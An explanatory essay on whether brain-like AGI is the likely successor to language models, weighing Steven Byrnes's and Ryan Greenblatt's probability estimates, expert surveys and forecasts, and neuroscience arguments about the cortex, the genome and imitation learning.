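# Is brain-like AGI the likely route to advanced AI if language models are not?

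## What is brain-like AGI, and what is the disagreement about?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence whose learning algorithm would work on the same main principles as the human brain's. It would run on computer chips and would not copy any particular person's brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, first published an introductory series of posts on how to use such a system safely in early 2022. He expects brain-like AGI to be the first AI design to match human intelligence, and to far surpass it soon afterwards.

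Most current work on AI goes into a different design, the large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach AGI. Even if he is right, whatever replaces them may not resemble a brain. Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance that it would at 50% at most. The two argued in the comments under Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay on why he still expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly ("foom") and to go badly ("doom").

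### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can figure out and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, without human intervention. Byrnes's usual test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. Groups of people can do this, but Byrnes judges that language models fall far short of it, a view he repeated in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). This definition emphasises the ability to figure things out more than existing knowledge. For example, an AGI that had never come across cryptocurrency would read up on it.

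Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Byrnes, like most people in the debate, also uses the term for models that handle images, have been trained further after this first stage, or operate software tools. So when he says that LLMs will not reach AGI, he means all of these models, including versions that companies have yet to build.

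Imitation learning means training a system to produce what people produced in the same situation. Byrnes attributes almost all the power of LLMs to it, and he thinks it is much stranger than everyday copying. In his example, Bob says something Alice does not understand. An LLM that saw Bob's sentence in training would learn to produce it in the same situation, whereas Alice would more likely say "huh?". She may well learn to predict what Bob would say, which Byrnes regards as useful but separate from saying it herself. Greenblatt is unimpressed by this distinction because people do learn from the examples others set, and he cares less about whether this is called imitation or prediction than about whether human data helps a system learn.

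Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. AlphaZero, the game-playing program Byrnes compares to brain-like AGI, learned from scratch, first reaching human strength and then surpassing it. LLMs also get some reinforcement learning, usually after the imitation stage, so LLMs and brain-like AGI differ partly in how much they rely on it.

Continual learning is when a system learns from experience while in use and retains what it learns. Brains do this all the time, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep changing as it runs. So a test of such a system would go out of date, because the system might fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out the week after.

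### The brain in two parts

Byrnes bases his definition of "brain-like" on a division of the brain that he sets out in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post of the introductory series. He claims that more than 90% of the brain by volume "learns from scratch", and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex (the folded outer layer, which he regards as the main source of human intelligence), the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Early in life, its outputs are random and useless. Experience gradually changes its billions or trillions of adjustable settings, which most neuroscientists take to be the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the outputs become useful to the animal. On this view, the genome supplies the learning rules and the overall wiring plan, and the animal learns the content during its life.

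The remaining part, less than 10%, is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It does not learn from scratch. It holds instincts that evolution wrote into the genome, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and it sends the Learning Subsystem signals that guide its learning, the most important of which is reward. Byrnes argues that human and squirrel cortexes, even if they run roughly similar algorithms, learn behavior suited to their own species largely because their brainstems reward different things. To simplify a good deal, a human's brainstem rewards social standing and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

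His account of vision shows how the parts fit together. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because that often means a bird. Byrnes argues that evolution cannot have attached this reaction to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns its patterns afresh in each animal and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent "expanding dark shape". The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own visual processing, which happens in the superior colliculus. By the same reasoning, it has no direct access to anything the animal learns. It can respond to sugar, but it can respond to debt or popularity only if some further mechanism connects them to its signals.

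Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. A system of this type learns a model of the world, uses it to make plans, and favours plans with high predicted reward. The design depends on the reward. If a programmer set the reward to zero in all circumstances in MuZero, an existing program of this type, it would keep making random moves forever.

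"Brain-like" describes how an AGI learns and thinks but leaves its motives open, so a brain-like AGI need not want what people want. Byrnes sorts what could go into a Steering Subsystem by whether intelligence requires it. He thinks curiosity is probably required, at least early in training, and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to human speech. He argues that affection and guilt are not required, citing high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but are still competent. Programmers could also add any other drive they choose, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects alien motives of this kind by default.

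It is unclear how far neuroscientists accept the two-part picture. The essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* in the magazine Asterisk praises it as a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but its author had proposed a related idea in 2016 and so is not a neutral judge. Byrnes thinks modellers in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would mostly agree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would not, because they hold that the cortex comes with specialised modules already in place. If they are right, the brain depends on much more than a learning rule and a set of rewards, and reproducing its principles in software would take more work than Byrnes supposes.

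### What the term leaves out

Brain-like AGI is different from three other things with similar names. One is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, made from a detailed scan. An emulation of a living mathematician would start with her memories, character and knowledge of mathematics, while a brain-like AGI would start out as ignorant as a newborn and have to learn mathematics.

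Brain-like hardware imitates the brain's material or circuitry, whatever algorithm it runs. Many such chips are silicon with circuits modelled on neurons. The CL1, a computer from Cortical Labs, contains 800,000 living human neurons, but these do not form a cortex with a hypothalamus to steer it. Boing Boing reported the CL1 on sale for $35,000. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to run on ordinary graphics processors, without special hardware.

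Borrowing one or even several features from the brain does not make a program brain-like in Byrnes's sense. For example, programs that learned by reward alone long struggled with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and researchers got them through it by adding something like human curiosity. In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists things the brain does that LLM developers already know about and use where they help, including feedback loops and several standard kinds of learning. He thinks the algorithm of the cortex is what's missing.

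### Five routes to AGI

A route, in what follows, is the kind of design by which AGI is first reached. There are five.

1. Scaled language models: the present kind of system with more computing power, more data, further training and better software around it.
2. Hybrids: systems built around a language model with substantial new parts, such as lasting memory or the ability to learn during use.
3. Brain-like AGI.
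4. Other new designs: learning algorithms that depart from language models without following the brain's main principles.
5. Whole brain emulation.

The boundary of brain-like AGI is not sharp, and hybrids with language models are the hardest case to classify. Greenblatt expects the early, weak version of any new algorithm to work in combination with language models, in which case a good idea from neuroscience might first appear as an addition to an LLM. Byrnes doubts that such additions would achieve much. He says the cortex is "the secret sauce", and the brain's other components are either of no use to an LLM or already familiar to the people who build them. He therefore sees little room for hybrids between language models and brain-like systems, whereas Greenblatt can imagine a wide range of them. This difference accounts for part of their disagreement about the route to advanced AI.

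AGI built with the cortex's algorithm would count as brain-like AGI even if language models, rather than people, worked out the algorithm. In that case, people who had bet on language models could fairly claim to have been partly right. Byrnes considers the possibility that LLM agents will discover the next kind of AI, but he thinks it unlikely.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments about brain-like AGI tend to slide between three questions, and a person can answer them in almost any combination.

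In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes that language models will not lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), no matter how developers extend them with data, further training or surrounding software. He does not argue for this there, saying that the world will probably find out soon, and he grants that he could be wrong. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think of language models as lying on a smooth, continuous path to ASI.

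That figure is Byrnes's impression, not the result of a survey. He names organisations where he thinks practically everyone holds the view, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He also describes opening the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and scrolling past 20 posts before he found one that neither dealt with today's LLMs nor assumed that they would scale to ASI. This is decent evidence about what people work on but weaker evidence about what they believe, since a researcher may study language models simply because they are the powerful systems that exist. Byrnes partly concedes this, writing that many of these people would readily agree that the algorithms might change before ASI if anyone asked them directly. He counts them anyway because they answer every other question about the future as if no change were coming. Greenblatt is a useful test case, since he replied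 in the same discussion that he has no strong conviction that LLMs will scale to ASI and that little in his outlook depends on it.

Greenblatt's doubt is mainly about whether the successor to language models will be brain-like if language models do not suffice. He wrote in a comment that he does not put "the majority of the probability" on brain-like AGI, even assuming that advanced AI will come from something very different from LLMs.

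Greenblatt's condition, "very different from LLMs", is narrower than "LLMs fall short", because a hybrid might succeed where a plain language model had failed and still resemble one. The estimate therefore in effect excludes such hybrids, and it still gives brain-like AGI no more than half of the remaining probability. Including hybrids could only reduce that share or leave it unchanged. Brain-like AGI could still have the largest single share, since someone who gave it 40% and spread the other 60% over a dozen rival designs could say exactly what Greenblatt said.

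A conditional probability assumes that its condition holds, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen. To use made-up numbers, someone might think there is a 50% chance that language models will fall short and, if they do, a 50% chance that brain-like AGI will come first. That person would give brain-like AGI a 25% chance overall. Someone else could also arrive at 25% with different estimates of both probabilities.

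Byrnes's argument that a better algorithm exists has to establish more to support brain-like AGI as the likely route than it did against language models. The human brain proves that some algorithm can found companies and invent sciences, but it doesn't show whether engineers will find that algorithm before another one that can do the same.

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how sudden takeoff would be if the successor to language models is brain-like. Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest usefulness to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that for brain-like AGI it would last two years at most and might be over almost at once. Greenblatt expects weaker and much more expensive versions to come first. Takeoff speed was the main subject of his comment, which opened with reasons to expect a slower takeoff. He copied one of its footnotes from an essay he was about to publish, *What does 10x-ing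 effective compute get you?* (2025), about how much AIs would gain from more scaling and better algorithms once they match the best humans. He made the remark about brain-like AGI in passing, as "part of" his disagreement with Byrnes, and added at once that it "doesn't explain all of the disagreement".

The speed of takeoff does not follow from the route to advanced AI. Byrnes points out that *AI 2027* also predicts that the world will change within months. In that scenario, language models come to do AI research themselves, and no brain-like algorithm is involved. And even if Byrnes persuaded Greenblatt that the successor to language models would be modelled on the cortex, Greenblatt would still expect it to be slow, expensive and only moderately clever for some time.

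## How much probability do researchers give to each route?

People forecast when AGI will arrive much more often than they forecast what kind of system it will be. Greenblatt made some forecasts about the kind of system in June 2025, in another comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. Those forecasts, together with his remark that brain-like AGI does not get the majority of his probability, imply that he gives Byrnes's route at most 17.5%, at least if AGI arrives before 2035. Byrnes is surer of his view but puts no percentage on it in the essay. Most surveys and forecasting questions on the subject are about a related question, such as whether today's methods will be enough.

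### Greenblatt's estimates

If AGI arrives before 2035, Greenblatt thinks it about 65% likely that LLMs will have "basically scaled to AGI". He would also count it as a success for LLMs if they fully automated AI research and development. He includes systems that start as language models and then learn by reinforcement to carry out long tasks on their own, so his definition of LLMs is no narrower than Byrnes's.

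He wrote that his estimate "isn't very well considered" and that he might change it substantially on reflection, though he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. That range includes both the view that language models will almost certainly reach advanced AI and the view that they probably won't.

He gives a much lower probability, about 30%, to ASI coming basically from scaled LLMs, and says he feels even more confused about this than about AGI. He does not explain the drop from 65% to 30%, or say whether the 2035 condition still applies. He does say that automating AI research makes large paradigm shifts more plausible, so he may expect language models to take over the research and then develop something that is no longer just a bigger language model.

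Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree less about ASI than the tone of their exchange suggests. Byrnes says that language models will never scale to ASI, and Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that ASI will come about in some other way. They differ more over what language models will do before then. Greenblatt thinks that if AGI comes soon, language models will probably have reached it or taken over AI research. Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, like Google or a programming library.

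Greenblatt also estimated the chance of a sudden large jump in capability, whether from a new paradigm or a burst of better algorithms. He put it at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any point before what he calls "crazy ASI". He defines a large jump as at least two years of AI progress arriving at once, which he equates with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for algorithmic improvements). He gives about 3% to the more extreme case in which a small team with little hardware goes from an unimpressive system to ASI in under two weeks.

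These estimates are not probabilities of a route, because a burst of better algorithms could happen within language models, and a brain-like system could arrive by small steps without producing a jump. Still, 10% is well below the 35% that Greenblatt leaves for everything other than scaled LLMs. The comparison is rough because the conditions differ, but it suggests that he expects most possible successors to language models to arrive gradually.

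### The 17.5% ceiling

Greenblatt never gave an overall probability for brain-like AGI, but his two comments together limit what it can be. Call the probability that scaled language models get there first *L*. Call the probability of designs that go beyond scaled language models but still resemble them, mostly hybrids, *H*. What remains is the probability of a design very different from LLMs, and *b* is the share of it that belongs to brain-like AGI. Then:

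P(brain-like AGI) = (1 − *L* − *H*) × *b*

Greenblatt puts *L* at 0.65. He does not give brain-like AGI a majority of the probability even when the design is very different from LLMs, so *b* is at most 0.5. He gives no value for *H*, but the result is highest when *H* is zero, so it is at most 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, or 17.5%.

His actual figure could be far lower without contradicting the two comments. If he gave hybrids 15 of the 35 percentage points, 20 would remain, and brain-like AGI could have at most 10%. If he also thought that only one in five very different designs would be brain-like, the figure would fall to 4%.

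The ceiling for brain-like AGI also depends on the 65% estimate for scaled LLMs. Greenblatt could imagine giving scaled LLMs anywhere from 30% to 90%. Brain-like AGI could have at most 35% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

The 2035 condition matters just as much, because it favours language models. They already exist and work, so they are the obvious candidate if AGI comes within ten years. If they fall short, AGI will probably take longer. One commenter in the same thread gave about 20% to AGI within a decade if the current wave of progress fizzles. Suppose someone accepts that figure, gives language models a 50% chance of ever reaching AGI, and gives a 60% chance of AGI before 2035 if they can. Language models then account for 30 points of probability before 2035 (half of 60%), and everything else accounts for 10 (half of 20%). This person would give language models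 a 75% chance of being the route if AGI arrives before 2035 (30 of the 40 points), but only 50% across all dates. By the same calculation as before, the ceiling on brain-like AGI would be 12.5% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 25% across all dates.

Greenblatt's 17.5% is therefore a ceiling only for AGI before 2035. Over all dates he could consistently give brain-like AGI more.

Another commenter wanted Greenblatt's condition to use an earlier year, 2030 or 2032. The commenter argued that by then companies would need new chip factories to keep increasing computing power at the present rate, and the easily available training data would have run out. If language models were still not close to automating AI research, that would be strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm. On this view, a forecaster should start moving some of the 65% to the other routes several years before 2035.

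Greenblatt's 65% includes cases in which language models automate AI research, and in some of them the first AGI might still be brain-like. There are few such cases if fully automating AI research more or less amounts to AGI, as his wording suggests. They matter more for ASI, where he leaves about 70% for other designs. Half of that is 35%, so on his view brain-like ASI could be twice as likely as brain-like AGI could be under the calculation for AGI.

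### How sure is Byrnes?

Byrnes expects both that language models will fail to reach ASI and that their successor will be brain-like. The probability of this combination is the probability that language models fail, multiplied by the probability that the successor is brain-like if they do. If "expects" means that he gives the combination more than 50%, he must give each of the two more than 50%, and at least one of them well above that, since 70% for both gives only 49%. He and Greenblatt definitely disagree about the second probability, because Greenblatt's figure for it is at most 50%.

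The only number Byrnes gives is for timing. He tends to say that the next paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from June 2025 means between 2030 and 2050, though he adds "But who knows". He doubts that researchers will get there in under five years, given where they are now and how fast they have been moving, but he doesn't rule it out. He also allows that it could take more than 25 years. For comparison, he notes that language models did not exist at the start of 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023.

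Only the first five years of that 20-year range fall before 2035, and Greenblatt's 65% applies only if AGI arrives before then. A person could therefore accept that estimate and much of Byrnes's forecast. They would think that if AGI arrives before 2035, it will probably come from language models. But they would also think that it probably won't arrive that soon, and that something else will probably produce it later.

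Byrnes put his probability of "doom" at 90%, with "all sorts of caveats", when Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, pressed him for a number in a February 2026 interview. This is not the probability of a route, but it is hard to reconcile with a low probability for brain-like AGI. Byrnes said he was more pessimistic than Liron because of the paradigm shift he expects, and he thinks language models would be unable to wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. If most of his 90% comes from brain-like AGI, he must think that brain-like AGI is very likely to be built. He didn't say how much of it does, and he mentioned nuclear war as another way for things to end badly.

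He used to say that language models would "plateau", but in the same interview he called that the wrong word because it implies that they stop improving altogether. He claims that some of their shortcomings will never go away, even as they keep getting better in other respects. When Liron asked whether their recent progress had surprised him, he said that he had never had a strong view either way, but that if forced to guess in advance he would probably have guessed less progress. He gave no sign that this had made him less confident that language models will fall short.

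Other people have described Byrnes's position more and less strongly. The description of the podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* says the episode covers why brain-inspired approaches "might be our most plausible route to AGI". The topic list below it calls the same part of the conversation "Why is brain-like AI the most likely path to AGI?" Neither phrase implies that Byrnes gives this route a probability above 50%.

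### What surveys and forecasters say

For a report on the future of the field, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Fortune (2025) reported the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said the month before that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI.

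The result is good evidence that many researchers doubt the first route. Byrnes's impression is instead that nearly everyone in AI safety treats language models as the path to ASI, but the two could both be right because they concern different groups. According to The Decoder, the AAAI survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America, so it mostly reflects the views of people outside the companies that build the largest models. Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question that produced the 76% figure, because participants could choose which parts of the survey to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the part on embodied AI (systems that learn by acting in a physical environment).

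The 76% is the share of people who picked one of two answers, not the probability that scaling will fail. A researcher who gave scaling a 40% chance of success and one who gave it 2% could both reasonably call success unlikely.

The answer "unlikely" also doesn't show what a researcher expects instead. Someone who thinks language models need lasting memory would give that answer, because adding memory is more than scaling, and that person expects a hybrid. So would someone who expects a completely new algorithm unlike the brain, someone who thinks nobody will ever build AGI, and Byrnes. LeCun's remark also leaves open what he expects, because rejecting "just scaling up" does not rule out a system that contains a language model. Doubt about scaling is therefore not enough evidence to count someone as a supporter of brain-like AGI.

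In a question more relevant to brain-like AGI, from the part on embodied AI, 80% of respondents agreed that concepts of embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy would be helpful. But these respondents had chosen to answer questions about embodied AI, and finding neuroscience helpful is a much weaker view than expecting the first AGI to learn as the cortex does.

Heads of AI companies more often give forecast dates than probabilities for each route. Fortune quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". A date that early leaves little time to discover a new paradigm, so his forecast suggests confidence in the current one, but he gave no probability for that route.

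Matthew Barnett posted the question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events. Deep learning is the method of training neural networks with many layers, and language models are one product of it. As of November 2024, 267 forecasters had answered. Their median was 95% and their mean was 85.1%, so some of them must have given much lower probabilities than the median.

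This 95% covers scaled language models, most hybrids, and any new design that still trains a deep network, so it does not measure confidence in language models alone. It may also include some versions of brain-like AGI. Byrnes expects a particular algorithm, and details that nobody yet knows could affect whether people would call it deep learning. The remaining 5% is therefore neither the probability of brain-like AGI nor an upper limit on it.

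The Metaculus and AAAI results are compatible, because a person can be nearly certain that the first AGI will use deep learning and still doubt that scaling current systems will produce it. That person expects a new kind of deep network, which could be a hybrid, a brain-like system or something else.

### Older polls

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked a question closer to the one that divides Byrnes and Greenblatt. They asked participants at a January 2011 conference how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain, and gave them three options from which to choose the most likely. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose a machine extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation), 12 chose one "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose a completely artificial one, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird.

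Sandberg and Bostrom found that the split was statistically indistinguishable from an even one. Answers did not differ significantly between fields, including between philosophers and people working in AI and robotics. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt", since this was an informal poll of a small, self-selected group. The middle option is also broader than brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense. Artificial neural networks took inspiration from biology, so a respondent who foresaw today's language models might have chosen it.

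Participants in the poll could also name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. One answer was agreement that "we now understand the core algorithms used inside the human brain", which is very close to what Byrnes thinks is missing. Several others named emulating an animal's brain, such as a monkey's.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

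Cognitive science was the most common choice, picked by 47.9% of respondents. "Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" got 42.0%, slightly more than artificial neural networks at 39.6%. Faster hardware got 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Whole brain emulation got 29.0% overall, but 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences picked it and none of the most cited authors did.

The 42.0% is the share of respondents who selected an approach, not the probability they gave to brain-like AGI. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and the percentages add up to about 470%, so each person ticked between four and five on average. Many who ticked computational neuroscience presumably ticked neural networks too. Someone could also tick neuroscience because they thought it would supply useful techniques for a machine that otherwise worked nothing like a brain. Müller and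 Bostrom attached little importance to the list. They included it partly to get people thinking about what advanced AI would require before asking when it would arrive, and they found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

The survey shows how open the question seemed shortly before language models. In it, 32.5% of respondents selected methods "currently completely unknown". Neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware, which together are most of what is needed to build a language model, each got less than 40%.

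Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that bear on whether Byrnes's timing is realistic. The organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 people who answered, 27 said within 25 years (by 2031), another 24 said within 50 years (by 2056), and 59 said it would take longer or never happen. Byrnes's range runs to 2050, so he is more optimistic about understanding the brain than a slight majority of that audience. However, respondents could have taken "architecture" to mean much more than brain-like AGI requires, and they answered before deep learning had shown what a simple learning rule can do with enough computing power.

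In the table, a percentage of respondents is the share who gave a particular answer. Only the entries marked as probabilities are estimates of how likely something is. A blank means that the person or group gave no number or set no condition.

| Person or group | Route or question | Figure | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Scaled LLMs reach AGI or fully automate AI research | Probability of about 65%; could imagine 30% to 90% | AGI before 2035 | June 2025 |
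| Greenblatt | Scaled LLMs reach ASI | Probability of about 30% | | June 2025 |
| Greenblatt | Hybrids | | | |
| Greenblatt | Brain-like AGI | Probability of at most 50% | Advanced AI comes from something very different from LLMs | June 2025 |
| Greenblatt (calculated from his figures) | Brain-like AGI | Probability of at most 17.5% | AGI before 2035 | June 2025 |
| Byrnes | Scaled LLMs reach ASI (he says they will not) | | | June 2025 |
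| Byrnes | Brain-like AGI (he expects it) | | | June 2025 |
| AAAI survey | Scaling current approaches yields AGI | 76% of respondents: unlikely or very unlikely | | Published March 2025 |
| Metaculus forecasters, on Barnett's question | First AGI uses deep learning | Median probability of 95% | | November 2024 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Computational neuroscience among the approaches that might contribute most | 42.0% of respondents | Several choices allowed | 2012–13 |
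| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Whole brain emulation among the approaches that might contribute most | 29.0% of respondents | Several choices allowed | 2012–13 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents | First human-level machine substantially inspired by biology | 12 of 32 respondents | One choice allowed | January 2011 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents | Whole brain emulation | 8 of 32 respondents | One choice allowed | January 2011 |

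## Why expect the brain's learning algorithm to be the route?

Byrnes argues for brain-like AGI in *Foom & Doom 1* and in the second post of his introductory series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). He doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. The human brain runs some algorithm that can found companies and invent sciences.
2. Human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, which runs roughly one learning algorithm throughout and starts from random values.
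3. The design of that algorithm is compact, since it has to fit in the genome.
4. People do not learn by imitation in the way an LLM does, so existing human knowledge sets no ceiling on what the algorithm can reach.
5. There is therefore a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and sooner or later someone will find it.

### The brain as an existence proof

People have built businesses and gone to the moon without help from a more intelligent being, so the algorithm in their brains must be enough for such projects. For contrast, Byrnes imagines people who are like current AIs. They could handle narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and coordinate the project.

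Byrnes is equally impressed by how much this one design can do. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes also lists farming, but one commenter, citing James C. Scott's book *Against the Grain*, objected that farming grew fairly directly out of techniques that hunter-gatherers used to gather plants. People also get better within hours at controlling an unfamiliar remote-operated robot, with no change to the brain's design.

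Another commenter called the billion-dollar company an "insane" standard for AGI, since very few people could meet it. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example, not a definition. He had picked something far beyond current AI to make it obvious how much was still lacking. The example works as an existence proof even if only one person in a million could build such a company.

A third commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* questioned what follows from the failure of language models at such tasks. The commenter wrote that Elon Musk could not have built a billion-dollar company at the age of five, and that he later became a chief executive by accumulating knowledge, without any change of paradigm. Perhaps language models are at a similar stage. The brain's example doesn't rule this out, because proof that one algorithm works is no evidence that another will fail. The objection doesn't apply if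 one already assumes that language models fall short.

### Is the cortex one algorithm?

The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers that differ in their types of neuron and patterns of connection. According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, the whole cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Asterisk calls the idea popular in neuroscience. Byrnes feels strongly that it is basically right but admits that opinions differ. In his version, a researcher who understood exactly how one area worked would be well on the way to understanding every other.

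Part of the evidence is anatomical. Byrnes says that the areas that process language look much the same as the rest of the neocortex, the six-layered part that makes up most of the human cortex. The three-layered parts also shade gradually into the six-layered ones. He thinks this gradual change could not happen if they ran unrelated algorithms, because no series of useful programs leads from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. Variants of a single algorithm can blend this way. For example, an engineer can shrink certain blocks of an image-recognition network until they disappear, and the network will still learn at every stage.

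The cortex is far from uniform, though. The primary visual cortex of primates has more than six layers. Layer thickness and neuron shape vary from place to place, and the areas connect to one another in systematic ways. Byrnes himself cites a 2016 paper by Glasser and colleagues that distinguishes 180 areas.

He accepts these differences and compares them to settings. A single learning algorithm can have different learning rates, wiring plans and errors to minimise in different places. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he adds that AI researchers could copy the settings from published neuroscience. He also argues that some of the settings must be unnecessary for intelligence, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. Uniformity is a reasonable interpretation of the anatomy, but researchers can't directly test whether the 180 areas differ only in their settings, because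 nobody yet knows what the algorithm is.

Whether the cortex starts from random values is a separate question from whether it is uniform. Byrnes points out that it could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still begin life with nothing useful in it, though there would then be little hope of finding a simple core. Uniformity does make a random start more likely. If the same algorithm runs everywhere, but the adult cortex handles vision in one place and planning in another, the obvious explanation is that each area has learned from different inputs. Transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, are a precedent, since the same design can learn to produce text, music or robot movements.

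Studies of newborns offer some support. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. If so, the useful things that newborns do must come from elsewhere, mainly the brainstem. Studies of infants are hard to interpret, because even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

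Byrnes also cites granule cells as evidence. These tiny neurons combine incoming signals in many different ways before passing them on, and he thinks the combinations are random on a small scale. Even genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the cells that do this job. If the combinations are random, the genome cannot contain instructions for using the output of any particular cell, so the neurons that receive it have to learn which signals are useful. Granule cells occur in the hippocampus and many areas of the neocortex, but Byrnes is not sure that the result from flies applies to vertebrates.

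Most of Byrnes's confidence comes from years of trying to explain facts about neuroscience and psychology by assuming that the cortex is uniform and learns from scratch. He says that a wrong assumption would probably have led him to a dead end quickly, and that the explanations have instead worked out well. This is weaker evidence for other people than for Byrnes, since he both chooses the facts and judges the explanations.

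### How much the genome can hold

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence comes to

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

The human genome holds about 800 megabytes of information, and it has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Whatever evolution built into the brain's learning algorithm must therefore fit in less than that.

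The bound makes it very unlikely that the genome specifies the brain's connections one by one. An adult's cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, so even if the whole genome were used to wire them, it would hold about an eighth of a bit per cell.

One commenter suspected that some of the algorithm lies outside the genes, in the machinery of the cell or the womb. Byrnes replied that the genome also contains the design for that machinery. He thinks epigenetic marks (chemical changes that affect which genes are active) carry much less design information than the genome, but he invited correction.

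The 775-megabyte bound is much too loose to show that the brain's algorithm is simple by the standards of AI. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of the core of a modern LLM. At 3,000 characters a page, that guide would be about 90 kilobytes, and the bound is more than 8,000 times as large. Another commenter guessed that only about 1 megabyte of the genome codes for the brain, though the comment's only reference was a webcomic. Even that would be more than ten times the length of Greenblatt's guide. But the same commenter thought the data centres that run LLMs probably use over a gigabyte of source code, so the comparison depends heavily on what one includes.

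A short description can also be very hard to find. The commenter who brought up the womb also argued that the genome's information is probably compressed, in which case it would look like noise and could hold more ideas than an elegant program of the same length. Byrnes agreed that nobody will get to AGI by poring over the genome. He uses its size only as a limit on how complicated the algorithm can be, and does not consider this his best argument.

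He expects some readers to object that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely turn up years after they became feasible, but he names a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics with a $1 million prize attached. Its proof could be elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to discover. This example is a good answer to the claim that no simple core exists, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone will find the core soon, because the hypothesis has been open since 1859.

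### Learning without imitation

Byrnes thinks that imitation quickly gives language models powerful abilities but inherently limits them to existing human knowledge. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that brains are different. He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from and created their own, Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says an LLM trained on no grammatical language would never start producing any.

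One commenter doubted that brains do so well unaided, arguing that a human brain is useless for reasoning without 5 to 15 years of training in which adults take an active part. Children learn language and much else by imitating adults, and humanity probably took centuries or millennia to develop language in the first place. Even children who rarely go to school grow up among books and other people's inventions. The commenter knew of several brilliant people with little conventional schooling but of none who had been feral children.

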